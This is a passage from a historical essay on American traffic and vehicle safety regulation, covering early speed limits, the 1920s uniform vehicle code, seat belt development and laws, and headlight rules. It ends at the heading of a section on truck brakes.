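Connecticut was the first state to regulate automobiles by law, according to *Setting Speed Limits*. Robert Woodruff, a state legislator, proposed limits of 8 miles per hour in cities and 12 elsewhere. The legislature raised them to 12 and 15, according to the New England Historical Society's *Connecticut Cracks Down on the Horseless Carriage With the 1st Speed Limit*. Even Woodruff's proposed limits were far above the British limits of 1865. Drivers also had to slow down for horse-drawn vehicles and stop if the horses became frightened. Transportation History's *1901* (2024) gives the maximum fine as $200.

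The rule about horses suited a pattern of road use that was about to disappear. It did little harm afterwards, because a driver who met no horses never had to obey it. Low speed limits caused much more trouble as they became outdated. The historian Peter Norton found in *Street Rivals* (2007) that the median limit that states set for cities in 1906 was 10 miles per hour, and local authorities often went lower. Indiana allowed 8 miles per hour in its cities in 1906 and had raised this only to 10 by 1919, when an ordinary Ford could reach about 40. Such limits failed in the sense that drivers widely evaded them and police could hardly enforce them.

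Legislators set low speed limits partly because of poor foresight, but also because they wanted to stop cars from going faster than horses in town. They kept the limits low for years after millions of people had bought cars.

States also began to keep track of cars and drivers. New York State required owners to register their vehicles from 1901, and Massachusetts and Missouri required drivers to hold licences from 1903. A licence did not necessarily mean its holder could drive. Rhode Island began to examine applicants in 1908, but Missouri did not until 1952.

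New York City's driving rules of 1903 lasted better, although William Phelps Eno, a wealthy resident who helped draft them, had horse-drawn carriages in mind. His traffic plan covered driving rules, hand signals, signs, pavement markings, licences and speed limits, according to Roads & Bridges' *Not Having Impact*. Much of this also suited cars, because two drivers who want the same piece of road need to know who goes first in either kind of vehicle. Parliament had much worse results when it applied its rules for traction engines to cars. Those rules dealt with the engines' weight and noise, while many of Eno's dealt with how drivers should behave toward one another.

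Cleveland's 1914 traffic signal and Detroit's 1915 stop sign are usually counted as the first. Other cities soon had their own, and each could choose its own colours, shapes and turning rules. These differences hardly mattered to people who drove only in their own town.

### The national conference of 1924

By the early 1920s many people were driving much further. In December 1924 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, complained that he could be convicted on a dozen counts between Washington and New York if he carefully followed the traffic rules of either city. He was opening the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1924). More than 900 people attended, including police chiefs, car makers, insurers and members of civic groups, according to Transportation History's *1924* (2021).

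The conference estimated that street and highway accidents had killed 22,600 people in 1923 and seriously injured 678,000. Deaths, injuries and economic losses had risen by 80% in seven years. The totals include accidents with streetcars and trains, but automobiles were involved in about 85% of the accidents. (The federal series for motor vehicles alone now gives 17,870 deaths for 1923.)

The officials in charge did not want federal regulation. President Calvin Coolidge told the delegates, "We cannot regulate local traffic by Act of Congress." The conference limited the federal government to collecting and spreading information, and expected the states to adopt uniform rules voluntarily. It also advised the states to leave the details to officials rather than put them in statutes, much as the Bureau of Standards had advised for its electrical safety code.

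The delegates made an argument similar to the claim that premature standards fail. In their report, they called for as few restrictive laws as possible because "restrictive measures written without regard to economic needs have always proved a failure", but they gave no examples. Low city speed limits would have been a good example, and the conference proposed to bar cities from setting limits below 15 miles per hour. Under its proposals, drivers on country roads could exceed 35 miles per hour but would have to prove that the speed was reasonable.

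The conference recommended that drivers be at least 16, pass a driving test, and have their licences suspended or revoked for driving drunk. People who already drove would get a licence without taking the test, so the bad drivers among them would stay on the road.

Its brake rule set a performance standard, which was that most vehicles should be able to stop within 50 feet from 20 miles per hour on a dry, smooth, hard road. This requires a deceleration of v²/2d, or 29.3²/(2 × 50) = 8.6 feet per second squared, about a quarter that of gravity. Modern brakes can slow a vehicle roughly three times as quickly, so the standard left plenty of room for improvement, and it didn't prescribe any particular kind of brake.

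The conference was more lenient with manufacturers than with drivers. Hoover said that a first-time driver had recently mistaken the accelerator for the brake and run down a friend of his on a sidewalk. The conference wanted the law to keep such people from driving, but it only "urged" car makers to put the two pedals further apart. The federal government did not set vehicle standards until more than forty years later.

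### A model code, a city ordinance and a sign manual

The conference met again in March 1926, with official delegates from 43 states. It approved a Uniform Vehicle Code of three model laws, covering vehicle registration and ownership, driver licensing, and driving on the highways (National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, 1926). The code was revised in 1930, which Eno Center for Transportation's *Herbert Hoover (1929-1933)* gives as the date of the code itself.

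The drafters knew little about what caused the accidents they wanted to prevent. Hoover admitted that a committee set up to study the causes had mainly found how little anyone knew, beyond recklessness and negligence. But he had some evidence that laws of this type worked. One study put the accident hazard 25 to 30% lower in states with modern motor vehicle laws than in other states. New York State had recorded 10% fewer automobile accidents in the first year of its new law, while the national total apparently rose by at least 5%.

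Four years later, the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Traffic Accident Statistics* (1930) provided better evidence. The committee compared groups of states between 1920 and 1928 and found that those with a strong central motor vehicle department and compulsory driving tests had done better. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Region | Rise in deaths | Rise in registered vehicles | Change in deaths per vehicle |
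|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | 91% | 192% | −35% |
| Middle West | 161% | 146% | +6% |
| South | 286% | 224% | +19% |

The North Atlantic states, which had the strict systems, also had older and denser cities, and their residents had taken up cars earlier. Their roads might therefore have become safer than the South's even without driving tests. The comparison makes it plausible that testing saved lives but cannot show how many.

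State law left many details to cities, so the conference followed the code with a model city ordinance in 1928. The ordinance gave pedestrians the right of way at intersections and motorists the right of way everywhere else, according to Papers Past's *Unified Rules*, a 1929 newspaper report. By then more than 3,000 municipalities had received copies, and automobile clubs were campaigning for local adoption. Wilmette Life (1928), a paper in suburban Chicago, listed safety, insurance and railway organisations among the supporters.

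At its fourth meeting, the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1934) reported that 34 of the 48 states and several hundred cities and towns had adopted the code and the ordinance "in whole or substantial part". This was quick for a voluntary scheme, but "substantial part" could cover much local variation. Daniel Roper, the Secretary of Commerce, said at the same meeting that he had driven through several states that each had a different system of signals and rules.

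The conference also kept revising its model laws. The 1934 version of the code had five laws, including two new ones on drivers' liability for accidents, and it added regular vehicle inspections.

Signs took the longest to standardise. State highway officials had a manual for country roads, and the conference had another for city streets. A joint committee began to merge them in 1932, spent nearly two years testing signs and signals, and won the conference's approval in May 1934. The merged manual was published in 1935 as the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, which still governs American road signs. The 1924 conference had recommended red stop signs, but the manual prescribed yellow ones because manufacturers had no red finish that would last outdoors, and red did not become the standard until 1954.

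### Norton's argument that the rules settled the use of streets

In his history of city streets, Norton argues that Americans disagreed in the 1910s and 1920s about what streets were for, and that traffic rules helped motorists win that dispute. His account seriously challenges the claim that standards should wait for stable use, because that claim assumes use will become stable without standards.

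In 1910 most city people regarded the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. They crossed where they liked, and their children played there. Judges mostly defended this custom, and juries tended to side with the pedestrian after an accident. Even in the 1920s an Illinois judge struck down a city rule requiring pedestrians to use crosswalks or cross at right angles. Speed was the main reason to buy a car, but by these standards a driver was in the wrong simply for driving fast.

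In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions to require every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The proposal alarmed motoring interests. The local motor trade paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it seven to one. Norton thinks this scare, more than anything else, persuaded the industry that it had to change how the public thought about streets.

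One of its tools was the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin, so the word made crossing mid-block look backward as well as dangerous. Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining the term to pedestrians who cut corners. In a New York safety parade, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

The industry also tried to influence the news. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented nearly all the large manufacturers except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for recording accidents. It drew its own conclusions from the completed forms and sent those conclusions back to the newspapers as statistics. Before any forms came in, George Graham, who ran the scheme, announced that pedestrians were to blame for most accidents. He also chaired the 1924 conference's committee on public relations.

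In Los Angeles, a commission dominated by automotive groups hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft a traffic ordinance, which took effect in January 1925. Downtown pedestrians had to stay within crosswalks and obey the signals. Where there were no signals, they could stop traffic by raising a hand. The Automobile Club of Southern California persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it explained the rules, and every local radio station broadcast talks about them each night for a week. The police then blew whistles at offenders, who usually hurried back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. Norton describes the ordinance as a model for cities across the country.

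The conference's membership lists support him. J. Allen Davis, who drafted the 1926 code, was associate counsel of the same Southern California club. William Metzger, a director of the American Automobile Association, chaired the committee on city ordinances in 1927–28. The 1926 conference also recommended fines for pedestrians who disobeyed traffic rules.

Only three of the nine associations that organised and paid for the 1924 conference represented car makers, motorists or taxi owners. The other six included two insurance groups, two railway groups and the National Safety Council. Women's clubs and parents' associations sent delegates, but none of the nine sponsors specifically represented pedestrians.

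If Norton is right, legislators could not have written neutral rules by waiting until people had settled on how to use streets. Low speed limits would have favoured walking, crosswalk rules would have favoured driving, and having no rules would have favoured whoever had the heavier vehicle.

### The case for uniform rules

Supporters of the new rules can reply that thousands of people were dying and that contradictory laws made matters worse. Drivers need to know what a red light means before they reach it, so visiting drivers and the pedestrians around them are safer if it means the same thing in every city.

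The need for uniformity is a very good argument for agreeing on signals, hand signs and the order of passing at a crossroads, where almost any rule works if everyone follows it. It is a weaker argument for the rules about pedestrians. Those rules decided who had to give way, which the need for uniformity could not settle. Every city could have adopted the same right to cross in the middle of the block, or the same 15-mile-per-hour limit, and the law would have been just as uniform.

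Supporters can also point out that the public wanted cars. The historian Scott Bottles, whom Norton cites as a rival, concluded that the people of Los Angeles chose to make driving easier as an alternative to public transport. Cincinnati's vote against speed governors fits this view, although opponents of the governors had far more money for advertising. But in a survey published in 1926, police chiefs favoured compulsory governors by 318 to 161, though the cut-offs they suggested averaged about 35 miles per hour, well above the 25 proposed in Cincinnati.

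Cars also changed how people used the street before the law did. Norton says that frightened pedestrians gave up space to cars and parents taught children to look both ways. In Los Angeles, pedestrians seldom used their new right to stop traffic with a raised hand, because they did not believe the cars would stop. A law that favoured pedestrians more strongly would have had the same problem unless the police enforced it against drivers. Norton is convincing about who shaped the rules, but it is harder to know how different the streets would have been under other rules.

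Between 1922 and 1928, motor vehicle deaths rose by 107% among adults but only 23% among children under 15, according to the statistics committee of the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety. The committee took this as a sign that safety education was working, and it probably was. But part of what children learned was to stop playing in the street, so the slower rise in their deaths also reflects the loss of a place to play, which accident statistics don't record.

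### Three death rates for the same years

Whether the roads became safer in the 1920s depends on whether deaths are measured per person, per vehicle or per mile driven. FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2025) gives deaths, vehicles and miles driven for every year. The per-person rates below divide those deaths by populations of 106 million and 122 million.

| Measure | 1920 | 1929 | Change |
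|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 12,155 | 29,592 | +143% |
| Per 100,000 people | 11.5 | 24.3 | +112% |
| Per 100,000 vehicles | 131.6 | 110.8 | −16% |
| Per 100 million miles driven | 25.5 | 15.0 | −41% |

An American was about twice as likely to die in a motor accident in 1929 as in 1920, yet each mile of driving was much less deadly. Both are true because

deaths per person = deaths per mile × miles per vehicle × vehicles per person.

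Deaths per mile fell to 0.59 times their 1920 level. But the average vehicle went 1.44 times as far, about 7,400 miles a year instead of 5,150, and there were 2.51 times as many vehicles per person. Deaths per person therefore rose to 2.1 times their 1920 level (0.59 × 1.44 × 2.51), because the growth in driving more than cancelled the fall in deaths per mile.

People at the time chose among these measures too. Utah Digital Newspapers' *Fourteen Thousand Auto Fatalities*, a newspaper item on the deaths of 1922, found one "ray of sunshine" in the fact that the number of cars had risen fivefold since 1915 while deaths had little more than doubled. Hoover preferred to cite the total number of people killed and injured.

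Deaths per mile are the natural measure of how dangerous driving is, but the early figures are unreliable. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* states that nobody estimated the miles driven before 1923, so the federal figures for earlier years must be later reconstructions. Even for 1923, the Council gives 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles, while the federal table gives 21.02. Both sources still show a large long-term fall.

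The timing of the fall in the death rate suggests that the national rules contributed little to it. In the federal series, deaths per 100 million miles peaked at 45 in 1909 and had dropped to 16 by 1926, the year of the Uniform Vehicle Code. In 1934, after 34 states had adopted most or all of the code, the rate was still 16. Deaths per vehicle rose by 36% over those eight years, almost entirely because each vehicle was driven further. The code may still have prevented deaths, since cars were getting faster and the rate might otherwise have risen. Showing that it worked would require a comparison between states, like the committee's, rather than the national trend.

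None of these rates measures the danger to people who only walked well. Dividing deaths by miles driven makes the figures look better when other people drive more, even though more driving puts pedestrians at greater risk. The statistics committee attributed about 55% of motor vehicle deaths in 1929 to collisions with pedestrians. At the committee's overall rate of 25.6 deaths per 100,000 people, about 14 pedestrians per 100,000 people were killed that year. That was higher than the 1920 rate for all motor vehicle deaths, including drivers and passengers, which was 11.9.

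## Vehicle design rules and the late arrival of the seat belt, 1930s–1968

In May 1946 President Harry Truman complained to a highway safety conference in Washington that people in his home state of Missouri could buy a driving licence for 25 cents at the corner drugstore. Traffic deaths were climbing again after wartime petrol rationing and would reach 33,500 that year. The Federal Highway Administration's *President Harry S. Truman's Highway Safety Conferences* (2024) describes the resulting programme. It covered accident records, uniform traffic laws, school lessons, police enforcement, road design, licensing and publicity, but none of these items dealt with how manufacturers built cars.

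The delegates to Truman's conference, like those of 1924, took safety to mean preventing crashes, and blamed most crashes on drivers. This was reasonable, since most crashes do involve a driver's mistake, but it led officials to overlook what determines whether people survive a crash. States had rules for brakes and headlights, which help drivers avoid crashes. Apart from laws on safety glass, they had almost no rules to protect people inside the car during a crash.

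*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, reports that General Motors (GM), the largest carmaker, held that preventing accidents was the job of driving teachers, police and road builders. The company also seems to have feared that any talk of crashes would make driving sound less fun and hurt sales.

Crash rules also came late partly because, until the 1940s, hardly anyone had measured how much force a human body could survive. A legislator who wanted a crash rule in 1930 would have had no test to put in it, much as there was no figure for a dangerous shock when the 1897 electrical code was written.

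### The second collision

When a car hits a wall, its front crumples and the rest of the car stops within a couple of feet. An unbelted driver keeps moving until the steering wheel, dashboard or windscreen stops him. Safety researchers call this impact the *second collision*, and it causes most of the injuries.

The braking formula, v²/2d, also gives the average deceleration of a person in a crash. In a crash at 30 miles per hour (44 feet per second), a belted driver who stops with the car over a distance of 2 feet decelerates at about 15 times the acceleration of gravity (15 g). If a driver's head instead stops within 2 inches against the dashboard, it decelerates at about 180 g.

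Hugh De Haven, an inventor without a degree, did more than anyone to establish this way of thinking. In 1917 he was training as a military pilot when his aircraft collided with another, and he was the only survivor. Nader recounts in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety* that other pilots called his survival luck, but De Haven looked for a physical explanation. He finished his service collecting the bodies of crash victims and saw injuries that he thought engineers could have prevented.

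*Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* (Ramsey, 2015) describes De Haven's later experiments. After seeing a driver's face badly injured in a 1935 car accident, he dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet. He then collected newspaper reports of people who had fallen from great heights and calculated the forces in eight of these falls. His 1942 paper covered heights of 50 to 150 feet. Without air resistance, a person who falls 50 feet lands at nearly 40 miles per hour, a speed that cars reach on the road. Because De Haven picked the eight cases for their survivors, they showed that survival was possible but not how likely it was.

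In March 1942 Cornell University's medical centre set up a crash injury project under De Haven. A year earlier, New York's chief medical examiner had objected that nobody could generalise from one person's injuries to another's because no two humans were alike. The project used a standard report form, which allowed researchers to compare injuries across large numbers of aircraft crashes.

John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, measured how much force people could tolerate by strapping volunteers, including himself, to rocket-powered sleds. The Air Force found that a properly restrained person could withstand 4,870 pounds of force without injury, about 29 times the weight of a 170-pound man. On his most famous ride, in December 1954, Stapp went from 632 miles per hour to a stop in 1.4 seconds, an average of about 21 g. His volunteers wore full harnesses, so the results were less reassuring for people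 wearing lap belts in cars. Stapp also ran the Air Force's research on car crashes, which began because crashes were putting more of its people in hospital than anything else.

Cornell turned to car crashes in the early 1950s, building on the work of Elmer Paul, an Indiana police sergeant who had asked officers to record how people died in survivable crashes. For sixty days, patrolmen and doctors in selected counties of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina filled in detailed forms on the damage to every wrecked car and the injuries of every person in it. The results, released in December 1954, showed that people thrown out of their cars were more than twice as likely to suffer a significant injury as those who stayed inside.

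Part of that difference probably came from the crashes themselves, because an impact violent enough to burst a door open is also dangerous for people who stay in their seats. Still, the finding cast doubt on the common belief that being thrown clear was safest. Cornell's researchers recommended seat belts and stronger door latches. John Moore, De Haven's successor, would not say how many lives belts might save, though others suggested they could cut deaths by 35 to 50%.

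### Optional belts without a standard

The American carmaker Nash installed seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. George Romney, an industry executive, later told Congress that customers had asked dealers to remove the belts.

By 1955 expert opinion had changed. The American Medical Association had asked manufacturers to consider putting belts in every car. Ford compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 similar ones without them, and reported an improvement of about 60% in injuries. Ford and Chrysler together gave Cornell $600,000 over three years, but GM refused to contribute.

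Howard Gandelot, GM's safety engineer, chaired an industry committee on belts that year. The committee's report called it "unethical" to recommend belts before anyone knew whether they did more good than harm. Gandelot said that research on internal injuries at Ohio State University had deeply impressed the committee. The experimenters had dropped drugged dogs in a cage with window-cleaners' belts across their stomachs, so the experiment had little to do with a belt across a person's hips. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the industry never published it.

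The industry also argued about whether to write a standard for belts. In November 1954 insurers, belt makers and others met to begin work on one at the American Standards Association, which coordinated voluntary standards. The carmakers' association replied that a conference on the subject "would be premature", and the project was dropped after a vote. The Society of Automotive Engineers published voluntary recommendations a year later.

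Meanwhile the number of belt manufacturers rose from about eight to 125. In early 1956 the testing organisation Consumers Union bought 39 brands, and 26 failed its tests. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets ruptured. The failures included belts offered as options on new Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards.

A belt standard does not seem to have been premature. Since 1950, government rules had required aircraft belts to hold 3,000 pounds. That test did not depend on where or how often people would drive, and a buyer could not perform it in a shop.

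### Whether safety failed to sell

Ford launched its 1956 models with safety as a main theme, at the urging of Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division. The cars had stronger door latches as standard, and a steering wheel with its hub set well below the rim so that the wheel would give way gradually under a driver's chest. Ford offered seat belts and padding as options, at cost. It spent a third of its advertising budget of nearly $22 million on promoting safety.

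Chevrolet pulled ahead in the winter, and in late January Ford's management ordered a return to styling and performance. The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* records that many in the industry concluded "Safety doesn't sell".

Ronan disputes this with sales figures. Factory sales fell 26.6% across the industry and 25.5% at Ford. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. One in seven buyers ordered belts, far more than Ford had expected.

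These figures are good evidence that talking about crashes did not drive customers away, but weaker evidence that it attracted any. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold 200,000 extra cars, but they worked for the division that had run it, and nobody knows how Ford's barely altered models would otherwise have done against a restyled Chevrolet. Ronan also repeats an accusation by the lawyer Ralph Nader that GM executives pressed Ford to stop the campaign. Even in the year of the campaign, six out of seven buyers did without belts.

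### Volvo's three-point belt

The usual American belt of the 1950s crossed only the lap, so the wearer's head and chest could still swing into the dashboard. Volvo's first belt, in 1957, crossed only the chest. When a door opened in a crash, it failed to hold some wearers, and they were thrown out.

Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on safety and rescue systems for jets, joined the lap and shoulder straps at a low point beside the hip and anchored that point directly to the car. In *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt*, Bohlin (1977) explains that the low anchor kept the lap strap on the strong pelvis and off the soft abdomen. The wearer could fasten the belt with one hand. Volvo made the belt standard in the front seats of cars it sold in Sweden in 1959 and in the United States in 1963.

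Bohlin's general idea wasn't new. He mentions a 1903 French patent for a harness with lap and chest straps, and Ramsey credits De Haven with inventing a three-point belt. Sweden's patent office hesitated over Bohlin's application because another type of belt already existed, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. Volvo added a convenient design that every buyer received.

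It also tracked the results. Bohlin's *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (1967) compared 37,511 belted and unbelted front-seat occupants of crashed cars. Nearly all the cars had belts, but on average occupants used only 26% of them. No belted occupant died at an accident speed below 60 miles per hour. *Value of Belts*, a newspaper report on the study, adds that unbelted occupants died at speeds as low as 12 miles per hour.

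The newspaper's totals allow a rough check on the size of the effect. It reported 2,445 people killed or injured, of whom 360 wore belts. If 26% of front-seat occupants were belted, 3.7% of them were hurt, compared with 7.5% of the unbelted, so the belt halved the risk. The newspaper's total of 42,813 people is higher than the number of front-seat occupants, probably because it includes back-seat passengers. Counting the extra people as unbelted lowers the reduction in risk to about 41%.

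The 60-mile-per-hour result is less certain than it appears because the whole sample included only 51 deaths. People who chose to wear belts may also have differed from those who didn't, and older occupants wore them more often. In later data weighted towards severe crashes, Bohlin found that the belt reduced all injuries by 24% and serious ones by 68%. All these studies came from the company that sold the belt, but they all showed substantial protection.

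### From state laws to the 1966 act

States began to require belts in new cars before Congress did. GAO's *Effectiveness, Benefits, and Costs of Federal Safety Standards* (1976), a study by Congress's auditors, names Illinois as the first, for 1961 models, though Wisconsin, whose law applied to 1962 models, is more often credited. About 30 other states had followed by the 1966 model year. These laws did not require anyone to wear the belts.

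The federal government first set safety standards only for the cars it bought. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration, which handled those purchases, to write the standards. The agency issued 17 in June 1965, to apply to 1967 models. Carmakers that didn't sell to the government didn't have to meet them.

Nader turned vehicle design into a national issue with *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which accused carmakers of knowingly selling dangerous cars and explained the second collision to a wide public. GM hired private detectives to investigate him. When this came out, its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966, and the publicity greatly strengthened the case for a tough law. The Senate approved its bill by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 371 to 0, according to the University of Delaware. The final act was much stricter than the bill President Lyndon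 Johnson's administration first proposed.

Members of Congress complained that manufacturers had taken ten years to make safety door latches standard after the need for them was clear, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*. The complaint was generally sound but unfair to Ford, which had made the latches standard on its 1956 models.

The table sets the main steps against the Federal Highway Administration's count of vehicles. All of them are late by the household measure.

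| Year | Step in the United States | Registered vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Sealed-beam headlights become standard | 32.5 million |
| 1949 | Nash installs lap belts | 44.7 million |
| 1956 | Ford's safety campaign | 65.1 million |
| 1963 | Volvo's three-point belt | 82.7 million |
| 1965 | Standards for government cars | 90.4 million |
| 1966 | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | 93.9 million |
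| 1968 | First federal standards for new cars | 100.9 million |

The U.S. *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* defined a safety standard as a minimum level of performance that was practicable, met a safety need and provided objective criteria. The government could amend a standard by order, without a new act. States could no longer enforce a standard that differed from the federal one for the same aspect of a car's performance.

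Congress gave the government less than five months to issue the first standards and required them to be "based upon existing safety standards", so officials mostly adapted the rules for government cars. One advantage of acting late was that officials could draw on years of crash research and voluntary standards.

Some of the rules for 1968 models were performance standards. One limited the force of a steering column on a dummy's chest to 2,500 pounds when the dummy struck it at 15 miles per hour. The belt rule was closer to a design standard, since it required manufacturers to install lap belts, and shoulder belts in the outer front seats of most cars. Bohlin believed his 1967 study had played a decisive role in keeping the shoulder-belt requirement.

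### Cars already on the road

The act's ban on selling cars that did not meet the standards applied only to new vehicles, up to their first sale to a user. Cars built before a standard took effect did not have to be changed. Congress ordered separate standards for used vehicles, but those that followed in 1973 covered worn brakes, steering and tyres and did not address missing belts.

Adding belts to an old car was possible but awkward. In the 1950s a mechanic needed two hours or more to drill through the floor and bolt on reinforcing plates. In some models the belt had to pass sharp metal at the base of the seat, which could cut it. Redesigning the steering column of a finished car was not feasible.

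The standards therefore spread only as fast as people replaced their cars. By GAO's figures, Americans bought about 69 million new cars of the 1968 to 1974 model years and had 105 million cars registered in 1974, so at most 65% of registered cars met the 1968 standards. The true share was somewhat lower because some of the newer cars had already been scrapped. The standards still spread much faster than new wiring rules did through old houses.

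GAO compared injuries to drivers of different model years in well over a million crashes in North Carolina and New York. Deaths and serious injuries were 15 to 25% lower in 1966–68 models than in earlier ones, and 25 to 30% lower in 1969–70 models. The 1971–73 models showed little further improvement. Some of the early improvement came before any federal standard for cars sold to the public took effect, so state belt laws and the purchasing rules were partly responsible.

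GAO estimated that the improvements up to 1970 had saved about 28,000 lives by the end of 1974. About $3 billion of their cost fell in those years, or roughly $106,000 per life saved, without counting the injuries avoided. Official estimates of the cost of a death to society then ranged from $52,000 to about $200,000. To estimate the lives saved, GAO assumed that North Carolina's crashes were typical of the whole country's, which it admitted was uncertain. A later study, *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), used data on 236,000 vehicles and linked the federal standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths from 1975 to 1978.

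### Sealed-beam headlights as a test of lock-in

One important rule for car design came a generation before the 1966 act. In older headlights, dirt and damp got in around the lens and tarnished the reflector, so the light grew dim. Carmakers, lamp makers and state officials agreed on a replacement called the sealed beam, which combined the filament, reflector and lens in one airtight unit. From the 1940 model year, American cars had two round, seven-inch sealed beams. When one burned out, the owner could restore full brightness by buying a standard unit that fit almost any car.

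This was a design standard, so manufacturers could not change the design until the law changed. To use four smaller round lamps in the late 1950s, they had to wait for some states to change their laws. The federal lighting standard of 1968 then made sealed beams a national requirement. By then, European carmakers were shaping headlights to fit the car's body and starting to use brighter halogen bulbs that owners could replace separately. The United States allowed rectangular sealed beams in the mid-1970s but did not allow replaceable bulbs until 1983, after a request from Ford.

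Sealed-beam headlamps were a real improvement in 1940, and it is hard to say how many crashes better lamps would have prevented in the 1960s and 1970s. But the rule requiring them clearly outlasted the reasons for it, because it prescribed a particular lamp, and the convenience of having one spare part for every car then became an argument against allowing any other. Haste was not to blame, since Americans had been driving at night for forty years and had 32 million vehicles when they adopted the rule.

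A different part of the federal standard later blocked adaptive headlights, which use a camera to find other vehicles and dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle their drivers. Europeans could buy cars with these lights by the early 2010s, but the American standard provided only for an upper beam and a lower beam, and an adaptive beam was neither. Toyota asked for a change in 2013. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed one in 2018 and approved adaptive beams in February 2022, three months after Congress had ordered it to act. Its glare tests differed from the European ones, so carmakers could not simply switch on the systems they already sold abroad.

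The regulators had good reason to worry about glare, which can blind an oncoming driver. But this delay also shows a risk of performance standards. The rules for the two beams specified how much light had to fall at certain points, and by then left the lamp's construction fairly open. But regulators had written them for headlights with two fixed settings, the only kind at the time.

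## Getting people to wear seat belts, 1968 to today

Federal rules required seat belts in every new American car from 1968, but few people wore them. In 1968 to 1971 model-year cars, 9 to 16% of drivers wore only the lap belt and 1 to 6% wore both lap and shoulder belts, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). The officials who wrote the rules knew far more about crashes than about how to get drivers to buckle up.

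The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the federal standards, has long paid observers to count seat belt use in traffic. *Restraint System Usage in the Traffic Population* (Perkins, Cynecki and Goryl, 1984) reports that only 14.0% of the 146,305 drivers observed at traffic signals in 19 cities between November 1982 and December 1983 wore belts. The cities were not a representative sample of the country, but the observers returned repeatedly to the same places, so the survey was a good guide to the trend.

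| Year | Observed belt use | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 11% | Drivers in 19 cities |
| 1984 | 14% | Drivers in 19 cities |
| 1987 | 42% | Drivers in 19 cities |
| 1990 | 49% | Drivers in 19 cities |
| 1991 | 59% | State surveys combined |
| 1993 | 66% | State surveys combined |
| 1994 | 58% | National random sample |
| 2000 | 71% | National random sample |
| 2012 | 86% | National random sample |
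| 2019 | 90.7% | National random sample |
| 2025 | 91.3% | National random sample |

The figures up to 1990 and for 2000 come from the Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*. The 1991 and 1993 figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Survey Shows Seat Belt Use Has Increased to Record 66%* (1993). NHTSA's *Occupant Protection* gives the 1994 and 2012 figures, and its *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) gives the last two.

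Some of the jumps in measured seat belt use reflect changes in survey method. For 1991, the old survey found 51% use, eight points below the combined state surveys, and the apparent fall in 1994 came with the switch to a national sample. The rise from 14% to 42% in three years was real, and it began sixteen years after carmakers were required to install belts.

### The car that would not start

NHTSA preferred *passive restraints*, devices such as air bags that protect people without their doing anything. Air bags were not ready, so from January 1972 carmakers could instead install a light and buzzer that went on for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by permanently buckling the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it. In 1973 models, 28% of drivers wore a belt, compared with 23% in 1972 models without a reminder.

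From August 1973, NHTSA required 1974 models without passive restraints to have an ignition interlock, which was meant to defeat these tricks. A sensor in each front seat detected when someone sat down. A circuit then kept the starter motor from turning until that person, once seated, had buckled the belt or pulled it out more than four inches.

The Transportation Research Board found only one federally funded study of the interlock that predated the rule. In that study, drivers of rental cars wore belts on 23% of trips with no reminder, about 50% with a buzzer and 56% with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. That should have worried the agency, because people have less reason to tamper with a car they are returning in a few days.

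*Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) tracked belt use in private cars. In February 1974, 64% of drivers and front passengers in 1974 models wore both belts, but by November only 41% did. In telephone interviews, 33% of drivers said someone had disabled their interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% got around it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs or starting the engine before they sat down.

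Many drivers had reason to be annoyed with the interlock. It had malfunctioned for 19% of them, most often by keeping the car from starting when the belt was already fastened, and about half of those were still driving with the fault. Only 31% called the shoulder belt comfortable. The interlock also stopped unbelted drivers from moving the car a few yards up a driveway.

After many complaints, Congress banned NHTSA from requiring interlocks on 27 October 1974, little more than a year after the rule took effect. It also banned the agency from requiring any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. NHTSA settled on a light and chime of four to eight seconds, which had no measurable effect on belt use. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers whose rental cars had the new reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder.

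Many owners evaded the interlock and Congress repealed it, but it did raise belt use. Even in late 1974, 51% of people in the front seats of 1974 models wore at least a lap belt, compared with 28% in 1973 models. The gain later shrank. A federal survey reported by Automotive Fleet in the late 1970s found belt use of 29.2% in 1974 models and 21.1% in 1976 models.

It is hard to call this rule premature, because Americans had owned cars in large numbers for fifty years and there was little doubt about how they used them. But NHTSA had not found out what drivers would put up with every time they started the engine, which it could have learned from a year of trials in private cars.

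### Truck brakes that failed in use

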